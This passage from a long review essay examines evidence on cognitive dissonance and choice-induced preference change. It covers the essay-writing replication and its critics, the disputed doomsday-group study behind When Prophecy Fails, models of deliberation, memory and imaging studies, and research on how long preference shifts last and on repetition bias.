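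### Why writing the essay changed attitudes

Students who argued for the policy became less opposed to it. Their support rose by about one point, compared with half a point among students who wrote about other topics, so the essay seems to account for about half a point. All the students read that the university was seriously considering the policy, which might explain the other half. The students remained firmly opposed on average, at about 2.6 on the nine-point scale.

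One reading is that Festinger's original theory was right and the later emphasis on freedom was a mistake. The conflict between the essay and the students' beliefs was enough to change their attitudes. Vaidis and colleagues note that some recent versions of the theory also put more weight on inconsistency than on freedom.

A simpler explanation is self-persuasion, in which people convince themselves by thinking of reasons. A student who spends five minutes listing benefits of higher fees may think of some she had never considered, such as smaller classes or better laboratories. She might oppose the increase a little less as a result, just as she might after hearing a good argument from someone else. Self-persuasion requires no discomfort or need for justification, and there is no obvious reason it should depend on whether she was free to refuse.

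The result also helps interpret the experiments with secretly altered political answers, which could not separate the effect of the false belief from the effect of giving reasons. Students in the replication knew they were arguing for a view they did not hold, and their attitudes moved anyway. Giving reasons could therefore explain part of the earlier result. However, the students rated the policy immediately after writing, when their arguments were fresh, whereas the shift in political attitudes was still present a week later.

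Bem's self-perception theory is harder to reconcile with the result. Being told to write an essay is an obvious outside reason for writing it, so the low-choice group should have inferred less about their own views from their essays than the high-choice group did.

Vaidis and colleagues also looked for the discomfort that dissonance theory requires. Students who argued for the policy felt slightly more uncomfortable than those who wrote neutral essays (d = 0.22) and considerably more conflicted (d = 0.58). This shows that the essays produced something like dissonance, but not that dissonance changed anyone's attitude, since a dull or awkward task can be unpleasant without being persuasive.

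If discomfort caused the difference in attitude between the high-choice and neutral groups, controlling for it statistically should shrink that difference. Instead, the difference grew from 0.46 points to 0.51, or to 0.63 when the researchers controlled for feelings of conflict. Within the high-choice group, the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up least favorable to the policy.

Dissonance theorists could reply that these students were still uncomfortable because they had not changed their minds, while those who had changed their minds felt better. That is possible, particularly since the researchers asked about feelings after asking about the policy. But the same pattern would appear if strong opponents of the policy both disliked writing the essay more and were harder to persuade. These analyses were exploratory, and Vaidis and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions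 from them.

A better test would have some students think of the same arguments without advocating anything, for example by predicting how the university would defend the increase. If their attitudes moved as much as the essay writers' did, dissonance would explain little of the change.

### Did the low-choice students feel free anyway?

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, longtime dissonance researchers, objected that the low-choice condition had failed. According to Sleegers and colleagues' account of their argument, students in that condition rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, higher than in the earlier studies the Harmon-Joneses had examined. If these students felt moderately free, they may have experienced dissonance too, and both groups would then have changed their attitudes for the same reason.

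Sleegers and colleagues, who include several leaders of the replication, checked this against 61 earlier studies that reported how free people felt. They agreed that their low-choice group felt freer than usual. But in nine earlier studies the low-choice group felt even freer, and researchers had interpreted all nine as support for the theory.

The objection has some force, but it depends on how freedom works. If more freedom always leads to more attitude change, the high-choice students should have changed more, because they felt about two points freer. The objection works better if people need only a minimum of freedom and many low-choice students had it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of the low-choice group and 85% of the high-choice group felt free enough. The difference between the groups would then be only a quarter of the real effect. A real effect of 0.81 would appear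 as 0.20 and one of 0.51 as 0.13, both above the range that the replication found. But a real effect of 0.3 would appear as less than 0.08, which the data on attitude change cannot exclude. The objection therefore explains the replication's result more easily if the real effect of freedom is modest than if it is large.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, 2024) suggested that laboratories and society have changed since the classic experiments. Consent forms now emphasize that participation is voluntary, and people routinely accept website cookies without feeling they have made much of a choice. The researchers therefore reanalyzed the replication data using how free each student reported feeling instead of the student's assigned condition. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who reported high freedom had moved toward it.

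This is weaker support for the theory than it looks because it lacks the experiment's main advantage, random assignment. The researchers assigned the reminder at random, but they could not assign how free anyone felt. Sleegers and colleagues point out that students with strong opinions may have felt less free while writing against them and also been less likely to change their minds. Grouping students by reported freedom would then partly group them by how strongly they opposed the policy, which resembles the selection artifact in free-choice experiments.

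Pauer and colleagues also found that, among students who wrote neutral essays, those who felt freer moved less toward the policy. Sleegers and colleagues note that dissonance theory doesn't explain this, since those students had written nothing that conflicted with their opinions. If feeling free had caused the change in the other groups, the reminder should have increased that change, because it made students feel freer.

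The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that students in the replication might have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic. Earlier research suggests that people may not change their attitudes if they blame their discomfort on something other than the essay. Sleegers and colleagues reply that this should also have eliminated the effect of writing the essay, but the effect remained. Their reply assumes that dissonance caused that effect. If self-persuasion caused it, blaming the pandemic would have made no difference.

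They have a better answer to the complaint that an unrelated task before the essay made the issue seem less important. If something so minor can prevent dissonance, they argue, dissonance should be rare in ordinary life, where people are nearly always in the middle of something. Even if one of these objections is correct, the effect of freedom depends on conditions that the theory had not clearly specified in advance.

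A planned follow-up, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, will use the same data to test whether the effects depend on culture or on self-construal, the extent to which people define themselves as independent individuals or through their relationships. An average near zero could result from opposite effects in different groups. Earlier evidence for such group differences came mainly from free-choice experiments, where the differences may have been artifacts.

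### The group that expected a flood

The most famous evidence for dissonance reduction came from outside the laboratory. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a great flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The three psychologists and their paid observers joined the group posing as believers.

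No saucers came. Early in the morning of the 21st, Martin announced a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. The group had turned away most reporters in the preceding days, but now it contacted newspapers to share the news. The psychologists had predicted that committed members who had one another's support would keep their faith and try harder to win converts, and they wrote that this happened. People who had given up jobs and reputations for a belief could not easily admit that it was false, but they could make it feel more credible by persuading others.

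In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly compares this account with Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, including a recently unsealed box of research notes. He concludes that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that its authors knew it. His evidence concerns what the group did before the prophecy failed, what the observers did, and what happened afterwards.

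The book claimed that recruiting surged after December 21, so its argument depended on the group having done little before then. But Martin had been sending out her messages since the spring, and some of them told her to spread the word. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of her main followers, had publicized the prophecy and lost his job for promoting her teachings. The book reports that apparently nobody published his first announcement, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing" on December 18, but this is weaker evidence against the book than the activity in the spring and summer, because the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then.

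Riecken had also become a spiritual authority in the group, which called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, and Laughead followed him. When Riecken confessed his doubts and asked for help, Laughead told him that he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened immediately and started writing, and the message about the canceled flood followed.

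Laughead's speech fits what dissonance theory predicts, but he gave it to reassure someone who was only pretending to need reassurance. Nobody can know what Martin would have written if Riecken had stayed away. Other observers also influenced the group. One invented a dream about being rescued from a flood, and Martin took the newcomers' mysterious arrival as confirmation of her beliefs.

The group broke up soon afterwards. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting. In 1955, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later attracted new followers, who compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, but these neither describe nor defend the failed prophecy.

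Kelly's case is stronger on recruiting and the group's survival than on what people privately believed. He accepts that members kept their faith for some days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted. Laughead told the same UFO magazine that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted. Kelly counts this as backing down, but Laughead was also reinterpreting the prophecy so that it had not entirely failed, which is close to what the book claimed believers do.

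Studies of other groups have mostly not found the surge in recruiting. Kelly cites a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s that did not start seeking converts after the disaster it predicted never came, and a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that recruiting suffered after failed predictions. Some scholars of religion still argue that movements usually survive such failures, but Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to study.

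A commentator quoted in *When Prophecy Fails*, The Debrief's article about Kelly's paper, says that the original study's flaws undermine the concept of dissonance less than Kelly seems to think. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *debunking when prophecy fails* goes further and argues that Kelly's paper defeats itself. He says the psychologists made a prediction, saw it fail, and then campaigned successfully to spread their theory, which would make them a better example of it than Martin's group. This argument works only if the psychologists came to believe their own story. Kelly argues that they misrepresented the events intentionally, and someone who knowingly misreports a result has not reduced dissonance by changing a belief.

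The first objection is more persuasive. Most of the evidence for dissonance comes from experiments that don't depend on what happened in Martin's group. The group was never strong evidence for the theory, because it had no comparison group and its members were partly following the researchers' lead. The group's collapse doesn't refute the theory either, since dissonance theory allows that followers could resolve the conflict between the prophecy and the missing flood by giving up the prophecy. Kelly's evidence counts against the book's narrower prediction that committed believers with support from one another would keep the belief and recruit for it.

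## How the change happens: timing, memory and the brain

The essay experiments and the doomsday group leave it uncertain whether people change their attitudes to justify what they have done. Timing offers another test, because nobody can justify a choice before making it. If a shopper comes to prefer the coffee-maker only after taking it, she may be rationalizing. If she came to prefer it while comparing it with the lamp, the change helped her decide. An ordinary free-choice experiment can't distinguish these cases, because the comparison and the choice both happen between the two ratings.

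The difference matters for hardening. If people rationalize, an accident can decide between two nearly equal options, and they will come to prefer the one they chose only because they chose it. If they refine their opinions, they prefer it because of something they noticed about it, such as how easy it is to clean, and would probably notice again if they started over.

A preference change that comes before the choice can still be a bias. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, cite experiments by Russo and colleagues in which people who leaned toward one option early on interpreted new information in its favor.

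### Effort, confidence and certainty

In *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, Lee and Daunizeau (2020) propose that spreading is a by-product of people's effort to tell two options apart. People are reluctant to commit to a choice they don't feel confident about, so when two snacks seem equally good, they keep reassessing the snacks until one looks sufficiently better. Their later ratings reflect the reassessment.

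The effort account and dissonance theory both predict more spreading when the first ratings are close, but Lee and Daunizeau argue that they differ on certainty and confidence. On the effort account, someone who is already sure how much she likes two snacks has little reason to reassess them. Dissonance theory implies that she should feel more dissonance if she is certain they are equally good. It also implies that a choice made with little confidence should leave plenty to justify, whereas on the effort account low confidence means that reassessment didn't separate the options very well.

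To test these predictions, Lee and Daunizeau had 123 people rate 108 sweet snacks, choose between pairs of them, and say how sure they were of each rating and choice. The table shows how spreading varied with each measure among the 65 people who made their choices after the first round of ratings and before the second. The last column gives standardized slopes, which are negative if spreading falls as the measure rises.

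| Measure | Effort account predicts | Dissonance predicts | Slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the first ratings | Less spreading | Less spreading | −0.30 |
| Certainty about the first ratings | Less spreading | More spreading | −0.07 |
| Confidence in the choice | More spreading | Less spreading | +0.20 |

The results for certainty and confidence favor the effort account, but the selection artifact could produce the same pattern. People who are unsure of their ratings probably rate less accurately, so their choices reveal more about their preferences that the first ratings missed. If two snacks with equal ratings really differ a lot in value, people will choose confidently between them, and their second ratings will tend to show the difference.

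The comparison with the 58 people who chose last is therefore more informative. Their ratings spread by 2.6 points, compared with 5.0 in the choose-between group, so roughly half of the ordinary spreading was an artifact. The slope for confidence was 0.044 higher in the choose-between group (p = .049), which implies a slope of about 0.16 in the group that chose last, whose choices came too late to affect their ratings. The slope for certainty did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .096).

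Dissonance could also explain the result for confidence. People reported their confidence just after choosing, so they might have felt more confident because they had already justified the choice to themselves. Lee and Daunizeau find this paradoxical, because dissonance about a choice means lacking confidence in it. But if justification relieves dissonance quickly, people could already be confident when asked. The result for certainty avoids this problem because people reported their certainty before choosing, but the control comparison for that result was inconclusive. The experiment makes the effort account plausible but doesn't rule out dissonance.

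People also showed slightly more spreading after quick choices than after slow ones, which seems odd if the change comes from effort. Lee and Daunizeau reply that effort can vary in intensity as well as duration, and they accept that response times do not settle the question.

They find further support in an experiment by Sharot and colleagues in which people "chose" between holidays they could not see, and so could not deliberate about them. The effect was only about 0.07. In two other studies from the same laboratory, ordinary choices produced spreading of 0.38 in the choose-between order and 0.11 in the choose-last order, a difference of 0.27. This suggests most of the effect depends on deliberation. However, people who choose blindly also have less to justify, because they never knowingly turn down anything attractive.

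### Rating the options while deciding

Lee and Holyoak tried to observe the change before people reported a choice. They recruited 178 people online, who rated 100 snacks on a 100-point scale, made 50 choices and rated the snacks again. One group chose by clicking on a snack. A second group rated both snacks in each pair side by side, then clicked on one. A third group only rated the pairs, and the higher-rated snack counted as the choice.

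| Group | People | Spreading by the time of the choice | Spreading at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 60 | n/a | 2.1 |
| Rated both, then clicked | 58 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Rated both | 60 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

The ratings of the options had already moved apart when people reported their choices, and they moved partway back afterwards. Lee and Holyoak conclude that people exaggerate the difference between the options while deciding, which makes the decision easier, and that some of the exaggeration then fades.

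The spreading at the end is good evidence of a real change. Researchers usually pair items that a participant has rated about equally, which is how errors in the first ratings create the artifact. Lee and Holyoak instead gave everyone the same pairs, taken from an earlier study. If preferences were fixed and rating errors averaged out, the average spreading over all the pairs should have been about zero. It was about two points in all three groups. Unless people simply used more of the scale the second time, this is hard to explain without some change of preference.

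The larger spreading during the decision is harder to interpret. Suppose a woman values two mugs at exactly 7, but each of her ratings is off by one point, up or down at random. When she rates them side by side, the ratings will match half the time and differ by two points the other half. If the higher-rated mug counts as her choice, it will be ahead by an average of one point. The next time she rates them, neither mug will be ahead on average. The ratings would spread by a point during the decision and then come back together, even though her preferences never changed.

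This problem is most obvious in the third group, where the ratings determined the choice. It could also affect the second group, if a passing impression influenced both the ratings and the click. Lee and Holyoak acknowledge that people in the third group may also have exaggerated the gap to make sure the computer registered the right choice.

They also measured fading by correlating the change up to the choice with the change after it, and found correlations of −0.50 and −0.43. These correlations add little evidence of fading, because an error in the middle rating increases one change and reduces the other. With equally noisy ratings, the correlation would be about −0.5 even if preferences stayed fixed.

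The timing is uncertain too. Lee and Holyoak say they cannot rule out that participants decided silently and then moved the sliders to match. This matters here because someone who has already decided could also have started to justify the decision. Lee and Holyoak suggest that the distinction may not matter, since the same evaluation would produce both the ratings and the choice. Eye tracking might help, because participants who looked back and forth between the snacks and the sliders throughout were probably still deciding while they rated.

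### Decisions as a running tally

Researchers often model decisions as a gradual accumulation of evidence. In such a model, a person comparing two snacks gets a noisy impression of which is better at each moment, and adds these impressions to a running tally. She takes one snack if the tally reaches an upper limit and the other if it reaches a lower limit. Each step in the simplest version is:

new tally = old tally + efficiency × (value of A − value of B) + random noise

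When A is much better than B, the tally rises quickly to the upper limit, so the choice is fast and predictable. When they are nearly equal, noise has more influence, so the choice is slower and less predictable. These models describe people's choices and response times well, but normally assume the two values stay the same throughout the decision.

To see whether this process could also produce spreading, Lee and Pezzulo estimated how far apart the two values would seem at the end of the decision. They divided the final tally by the efficiency and the time taken, then compared the result with the gap between the person's first ratings.

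Suppose A starts 0.1 ahead, the efficiency is 1 and the limits are 1 and −1. Without noise, the tally reaches 1 after ten steps, and the estimated gap is still 0.1. If favorable noise gets it there in five steps, the estimate is 0.2, so the spreading is 0.1. If noise takes it to −1 in five steps, the person chooses B, which now seems 0.2 better than A instead of 0.1 worse, so the spreading is 0.3.

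Lee and Pezzulo simulated three versions of the model, using snack ratings from 457 people in two earlier studies. The first used only each snack's overall value. The second kept separate tallies for pleasure and nutrition. The third also let one of these attributes enter the decision later than the other. They fitted each version to people's actual choices and response times.

| | Spreading, easy choices | Spreading, hard choices | Hard choices that matched the first ratings | More spreading when attributes differed more |
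|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual participants | −0.02 | 0.08 | 76% | Yes |
| Plain model | 0.04 | 0.31 | 66% | No |
| Separate attributes | −0.04 | 0.23 | 56% | Yes |
| Separate attributes, different start times | −0.01 | 0.23 | 56% | Yes |

All three versions produced more spreading after hard choices. The plain version did so only because of noise, and it did not reproduce the pattern in the last column, that people's ratings spread more after a choice between, say, a chocolate bar and an orange than after one between two similar chocolate bars. A model based only on overall value cannot reproduce this pattern. The pattern is also consistent with dissonance theory, which predicts more spreading when each option has merits the other lacks.

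Lee and Pezzulo conclude that their process can fully explain spreading without dissonance. Their simulations support the weaker claim that deliberation could produce spreading with some of the right features. All three versions overestimated spreading after hard choices by a factor of three or four. The two versions with separate attributes were also worse than the plain one at matching how consistently people chose. Lee and Pezzulo did not simulate the second ratings, because nobody has a suitable model of how people rate single items. They assumed those ratings would resemble the estimate at the end of the decision. If that estimate partly fades, the fading would account for some of the excess.

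In the plain version, a person's estimates can also change during deliberation without becoming more accurate. The chosen snack seems better at the end mainly because of random noise. If the person relies on that estimate later, a near-tie settled by chance could leave her with a lasting preference, even though she never tried to justify her choice.

### Preferences over a series of choices

Most free-choice experiments use each item in only one choice, so they reveal little about how one choice affects the next. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed an experiment that repeated the items. Thirty people said how much they would pay, from $0 to $3, for each of 60 snacks, then each made 210 choices between pairs of snacks. Each snack appeared seven times, and 60 of the pairs appeared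 twice.

People took the snack they had priced higher in only 64% of the choices. When a pair appeared again, people were more likely to repeat their earlier choice if less time had passed. Completely fixed preferences would not produce that pattern, so people's preferences were changing in some way during the session.

Zylberberg and colleagues described the changes with a simple rule. After each choice, they raised the value of the chosen snack by a fixed amount and lowered the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The amount that best predicted each person's choices averaged 18 cents. If someone starts by valuing pretzels and crackers at $1.50 each and takes the pretzels, the rule puts them at $1.68 and $1.32. The adjusted values also predicted how long people took to decide, although they had not used response times to calculate those values. When they let the two amounts differ,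 chosen snacks gained more than rejected ones lost.

The 18 cents probably includes some artifact. If someone underpriced pretzels at the start, she will choose them often, and raising their value after each choice will correct the mistake even if her tastes never change. Zylberberg and colleagues tested for this by applying the rule to the choices in reverse order. With fixed tastes, the order should not matter. The rule fitted the choices better in the true order, so the values did change, but even in reverse it fitted them better than the original prices did. The difference between the two orders appeared again in a second set of data but not in a third, in which people alternated between choosing the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

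Zylberberg and colleagues offer an alternative to the idea, suggested by the rule, that choosing a snack increases its value. They built an accumulation model in which noise persists, whereas standard models treat each moment's noise as independent of the last. A random rise in a snack's appeal counts as evidence for it, lasts for a while, and carries over to the next choice that includes it. This could represent something like a craving for salt, which leads a person to take the pretzels now and makes her likely to take them again soon.

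When the researchers simulated choices with this model and then applied their rule, they got adjustments of about the same size as in the real data, even though choosing a snack in the model doesn't make anyone like it more. Zylberberg and colleagues say they cannot determine whether the values change during deliberation or after the choice.

Under the rule, every choice adds to the chosen item's lead, so an early accidental choice can harden into a strong preference. In the model, a snack's appeal fluctuates around its original value, so an accidental advantage eventually wears off. Both can describe a single session in which each snack appears seven times, but their predictions should differ over a longer series.

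### Remembering the choice

People presumably need some memory of a choice to justify it by changing their preferences, or to infer their preferences from it. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues therefore attracted attention in 2001 when they reported that patients with amnesia showed normal spreading, despite remembering their choices very poorly. This seemed to show that dissonance reduction is automatic and needs no conscious memory.

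The statistical critique removes most of the support for that conclusion. The patients ranked items before and after choosing, and Izuma and Murayama list this procedure as open to the artifact. A patient who completely forgets a choice can still have stable tastes, which would produce spreading even if the choice had no effect on her. Normal spreading is therefore no longer evidence that choosing changed the patients' preferences, though the study doesn't show that it left them unchanged.

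Later studies with better controls point the other way. Salti and colleagues (2014) and Chammat and colleagues (2017) found that people's preferences for items changed only if they could later recall the choice they had made. Voigt, Murawski and colleagues (2019) found the same in *Hard Decisions Shape the Neural Coding of Preferences*. Their 22 participants arrived hungry and said how much they would pay for snacks, up to four Australian dollars. They made some choices before pricing the snacks again and others afterwards, knowing they might get to buy one of the snacks they chose.

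At the end, participants said whether they had chosen or rejected each snack, and whether they were certain or guessing. They remembered about a third of their hard choices correctly and with certainty. The table shows the spreading after hard choices, in Australian dollars, calculated from the coefficients Voigt and colleagues report.

| | Choose-last order | Choose-between order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
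| Correctly remembered with certainty | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| All other choices | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

When people did not remember a choice, the gap in value between chosen and rejected snacks widened by 40 cents, but all of that was a statistical artifact. When they remembered it, choosing seems to have added about 26 cents to the gap. About 18 cents of that came from rejected snacks losing value, and the rest from chosen snacks gaining value.

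Voigt, Murawski and Bode (2017) note in *Endogenous Formation of Preferences* that some earlier studies with the choose-last control found a preference change only for rejected items, while others found one only for chosen items. In their own experiments, preferences for both changed, but only when people could really buy the snacks.

The link with memory fits rationalization and self-perception well, but the causation could run the other way. Lee and Daunizeau suggest that people may reassess the options more during difficult choices and remember those choices better. Voigt and colleagues add that some items may attract more attention, which could both change their value and make them more memorable.

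People might also infer what they chose from what they now like. Someone who finds the pretzels very appealing may feel certain that she took them. Separating certain answers from guesses reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because people can be certain of an inference. Choices in the choose-between order were also older by the time of the memory test, so people may have relied more on their current preferences to recall them. That would make remembered choices look more influential in that order. A stronger test would interfere with people's memory of randomly selected choices and then measure whether their preferences still changed.

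### Brain activity after and during the choice

Brain imaging could help by providing a measure of preference other than what people say, and by recording brain activity while they are deciding. Most of the imaging studies use functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow activity in nerve cells.

Sharot, De Martino and Dolan (2009), in *How choice reveals and shapes expected hedonic outcome*, examined the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, a deep brain region that responds to reward. Activity there differed more between selected and rejected options after the decision than before it. But even before people chose, activity there reflected the choices they would make. Izuma and Murayama point out that brain activity is subject to the same artifact as ratings.

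Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010), in *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change*, addressed this by adding the choose-last control. They still found that choosing changed both people's ratings and activity in their striatum. This makes it less likely that people only adjusted their answers to look consistent, since that would not obviously change the brain's response to the items.

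They also found that activity in two other regions tracked how much dissonance each choice should have caused: the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds to conflict, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and decision-making. This is weaker evidence for dissonance, because neither region responds only to dissonance. Voigt and colleagues, for example, found that part of the anterior cingulate was more active during hard choices than easy ones, before people had chosen. Comparing preferences before and after a choice also cannot show when the change began.

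Voigt and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose. During hard choices, activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, a region toward the back of the brain with roles in attention and memory, predicted how much people would later change the prices they gave to items whose choice they remembered. Voigt and colleagues found no significant relationship when they repeated the analysis on choices that people made after both ratings. They conclude that people already adjust their preferences while making up their minds.

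The result is compatible with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. Brain activity during a choice can predict a later change in preference without being part of the process that causes it. A choice that causes more conflict might produce both more brain activity and more justification afterwards. The study also had only 22 participants, so finding a significant result in one set of choices and not in the other is weak evidence that the two sets differed. Voigt and colleagues accept that the prefrontal activity could reflect some other process that accompanies the change.

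They also tracked people's eyes during hard choices. On average, people looked at the snack they chose for 694 milliseconds and at the one they rejected for 635. The longer they looked at the chosen snack relative to the other, the more they later offered for it, even after the researchers accounted for its original price. Looking longer may have helped people notice more of the snack's good points, or familiarity alone may have made it more appealing. Either could turn a chance difference in looking time into a preference. But people may also have looked longer at a snack they already liked slightly more, and this analysis had no choose-last control to allow for that.

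Zylberberg and colleagues found a related signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that represents how much people value things. Activity there followed the values their rule had adjusted after each choice, even after the researchers accounted for the original prices. This suggests that the adjusted values partly reflect what people wanted during the session. It doesn't show that choosing changed what they wanted, because a craving that lasted several choices would produce the same signal.

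The most direct evidence for a process after the choice comes from experiments that disturb the brain instead of only measuring it. Lee and Daunizeau describe two in which researchers stimulated parts of the frontal cortex after people had chosen, and the usual change in preference shrank. *A causal role for posterior medial frontal cortex in choice-induced preference change* (Izuma, Akula, Murayama and three colleagues, 2015) reports one of them. If deliberation had already fixed the new preferences, disturbing the brain afterwards should have made no difference.

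Lee and Daunizeau reply that the stimulation may have disrupted a change that had already happened during deliberation but was not yet stable. That is possible, so these experiments do not prove that people justify their choices. But the experiments do suggest that the change can still be disrupted after the choice is made, so something that happens afterwards helps determine whether it lasts until the next rating.

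## How long the effect lasts, and what happens outside the laboratory

Most of the experiments so far measured preferences again in the same session as the choice, so they don't show whether a shift lasts beyond that session. An early choice becomes hard to reverse only if the preference it created is still there when the person next faces that choice, or grows each time she repeats it. Researchers have tested for lasting changes by waiting before measuring preferences again, and for growing ones by having people choose the same thing many times.

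### Minutes, weeks and years

*When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for odors, describes two early experiments on timing. Frey and colleagues had people rate books immediately after a choice or 3, 10 or 30 minutes later, and the ratings had spread apart equally at every delay. In Walster's experiment on jobs, the ratings had not changed immediately after the choice. At 4 minutes the rejected job had gained and the chosen one had lost, which Walster attributed to regret. At 15 minutes the ratings had spread in favor of the chosen job, and at 90 minutes they again showed no change.

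Neither experiment had a choose-last control, but the selection artifact explains Frey and colleagues' result better than Walster's. The artifact comes from errors in the first ratings, so if preferences stay fixed, it should be the same size at any delay. Frey and colleagues found steady spreading across delays, which is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change. Walster's results varied with the delay, which the artifact cannot explain if the groups differed only in how long they waited. Unless the variation was chance, choosing had some effect on those people, and it was gone within an hour and a half.

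Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) tested for the effect after a much longer delay in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, 39 undergraduates rated how happy they would be to vacation at each of 80 destinations, chose between pairs of similar ones, and rated them all again. They gave a third set of ratings two and a half to three years later. Sharot and colleagues report that the choices had altered preferences in both the second and third ratings. The Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make* adds that preferences did not change when a computer told people which destination to choose.

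The selection artifact could produce all of these results, because it would last as long as people's tastes did and would not arise when a computer picked the destination. The conclusion therefore depends on the study's choose-last control.

Izuma and Murayama have two objections. The first is that the control choices came about three years after the original ones and may not have been equally noisy. In the mug example, selection produced a spreading of 0.6 on the first day if the woman took the better mug 80% of the time. Suppose that over three years each mug has a one-in-four chance of switching between a value of 6 and a value of 8. She still takes the mug she now prefers 80% of the time, but when one mug was better at the start, she takes that one only 65% of the time. Her late choice then accounts for only 0.3 points of the first day's artifact, and the other 0.3 would look like an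 immediate effect of choosing.

For the ratings made three years later, the error is in the opposite direction. Her late choice and her last ratings both reflect her current tastes, so the control spreading is 0.6. Her original choice reflects her old tastes, so its artifact has shrunk to 0.3. Subtracting 0.6 instead of 0.3 would understate a real effect by 0.3 points.

The second objection is that Sharot and colleagues reported a significant difference from the control for the immediate ratings but not for the later ones. That is a serious gap in a study of lasting change, although drifting tastes could have made the later comparison too strict. The study does not establish whether any effect of choosing lasted three years.

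Experiments that swap people's answers avoid the selection problem, but their results differ on how long the effect lasts. Taya and colleagues showed people in Singapore faces they had not chosen as if they had chosen them. Two weeks later, participants rated these faces no differently from those in trials without a swap, and the researchers suggest that any change had faded by then. The shift in political attitudes after false feedback, described earlier, was still there after a week. The studies differed in subject matter and procedure as well as in delay, so they don't show whether changes in political opinions last longer than changes in opinions of strangers' faces.

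### Choosing the same thing many times

A small preference could last for years if each repetition of the choice strengthened it. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) tested whether repetition has this effect in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*. They analyzed nine new datasets from 349 people and six older ones from another 350.

In the simpler tasks, people repeatedly chose between two abstract images, A and B, and between two others, C and D. Each image had a fixed chance of paying ten euro cents. A and C paid equally often, but the researchers didn't offer them together until people had finished learning and taken a three-minute break.

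| Task | A against B | C against D | People | Chose C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw both results | 70% against 50%, 30 rounds | 70% against 20%, 30 rounds | 94 | 73% |
| Saw only the chosen result | 70% against 50%, 30 rounds | 70% against 20%, 30 rounds | 49 | 63% |
| Saw both results, more rounds with A | 70% against 50%, 50 rounds | 70% against 40%, 30 rounds | 49 | 29% |

(The first row combines three versions with slightly different chances of winning. A and C were equal in all of them.)

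C was much better than D, so people quickly learned to take it and chose it more often than A. That could explain why they later preferred C to A, but C might also have seemed better because it was paired with a worse option than A was. The task in the last row separates these explanations. C was still paired with the worse option, but people chose A more often because they had more rounds with it, and most later preferred A.

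However, the extra rounds changed more than the number of choices. A paid out about 35 times in 50 rounds and C about 21 times in 30, so someone who remembered only the number of wins would prefer A. People had also seen A more often. The experiment is good evidence that a history with an option can make it more attractive than an equally rewarding one, but it doesn't show that choosing the option caused the effect.

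People also rated images as more likely to pay if they had chosen them more often. Among pairs with equal payoffs, the correlation between the difference in choices and the difference in ratings was 0.43. Part of this could be selection again, because someone who overestimates an image will both choose it more and rate it higher. But an older set of data suggests that choosing also plays a role. In that data, people sometimes had to take the second-best option because the best was unavailable, and Wagner and colleagues' model fitted better when these forced choices did not add to the tendency to repeat a choice.

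Their model combines what people learn from rewards with a separate repetition bias. After each choice, the bias changes as follows:

- for the chosen option, new bias = old bias + rate × (1 − old bias)
- for the rejected option, new bias = old bias − rate × old bias

The model adds this bias to the option's learned value to predict the next choice. With a rate of 0.1 and a starting bias of zero, an option's bias rises to 0.65 after ten choices and 0.88 after twenty. If the person then takes the other option ten times in a row, the bias falls to 0.31. In this model, an early accidental choice can therefore grow into a strong tendency, but the bias grows more slowly as it nears a ceiling, and choosing differently reverses it. *Repeated choices can strengthen later preferences, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the model did best in 12 of the 15 data sets and second best in the other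 three.

Other laboratory studies also find that people tend to repeat their past actions. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues, 2025) found that its 70 participants tended to repeat sequences of actions, over and above their pursuit of rewards. In *Is value-based choice repetition susceptible to medial frontal transcranial direct current stimulation*, people took longer to decide when they switched from their previous choice. We would expect this from a habit, which can make someone repeat an action without wanting its result any more than before.

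*Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* describes an experiment that comes closer to assigning the choice. Forty people chose between a cue linked to a high reward and one linked to a middling reward, so most of them had an obvious reason to choose the high-reward cue. They later preferred that cue to another high-reward cue that had not appeared in those choices. Alós-Ferrer and Granic looked for this kind of effect with lotteries and did not find it. But people had seen the chosen cue more recently and more often than the other high-reward cue, so familiarity could explain the preference. In the lottery experiment, familiarity made no difference.

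### Loyal shoppers

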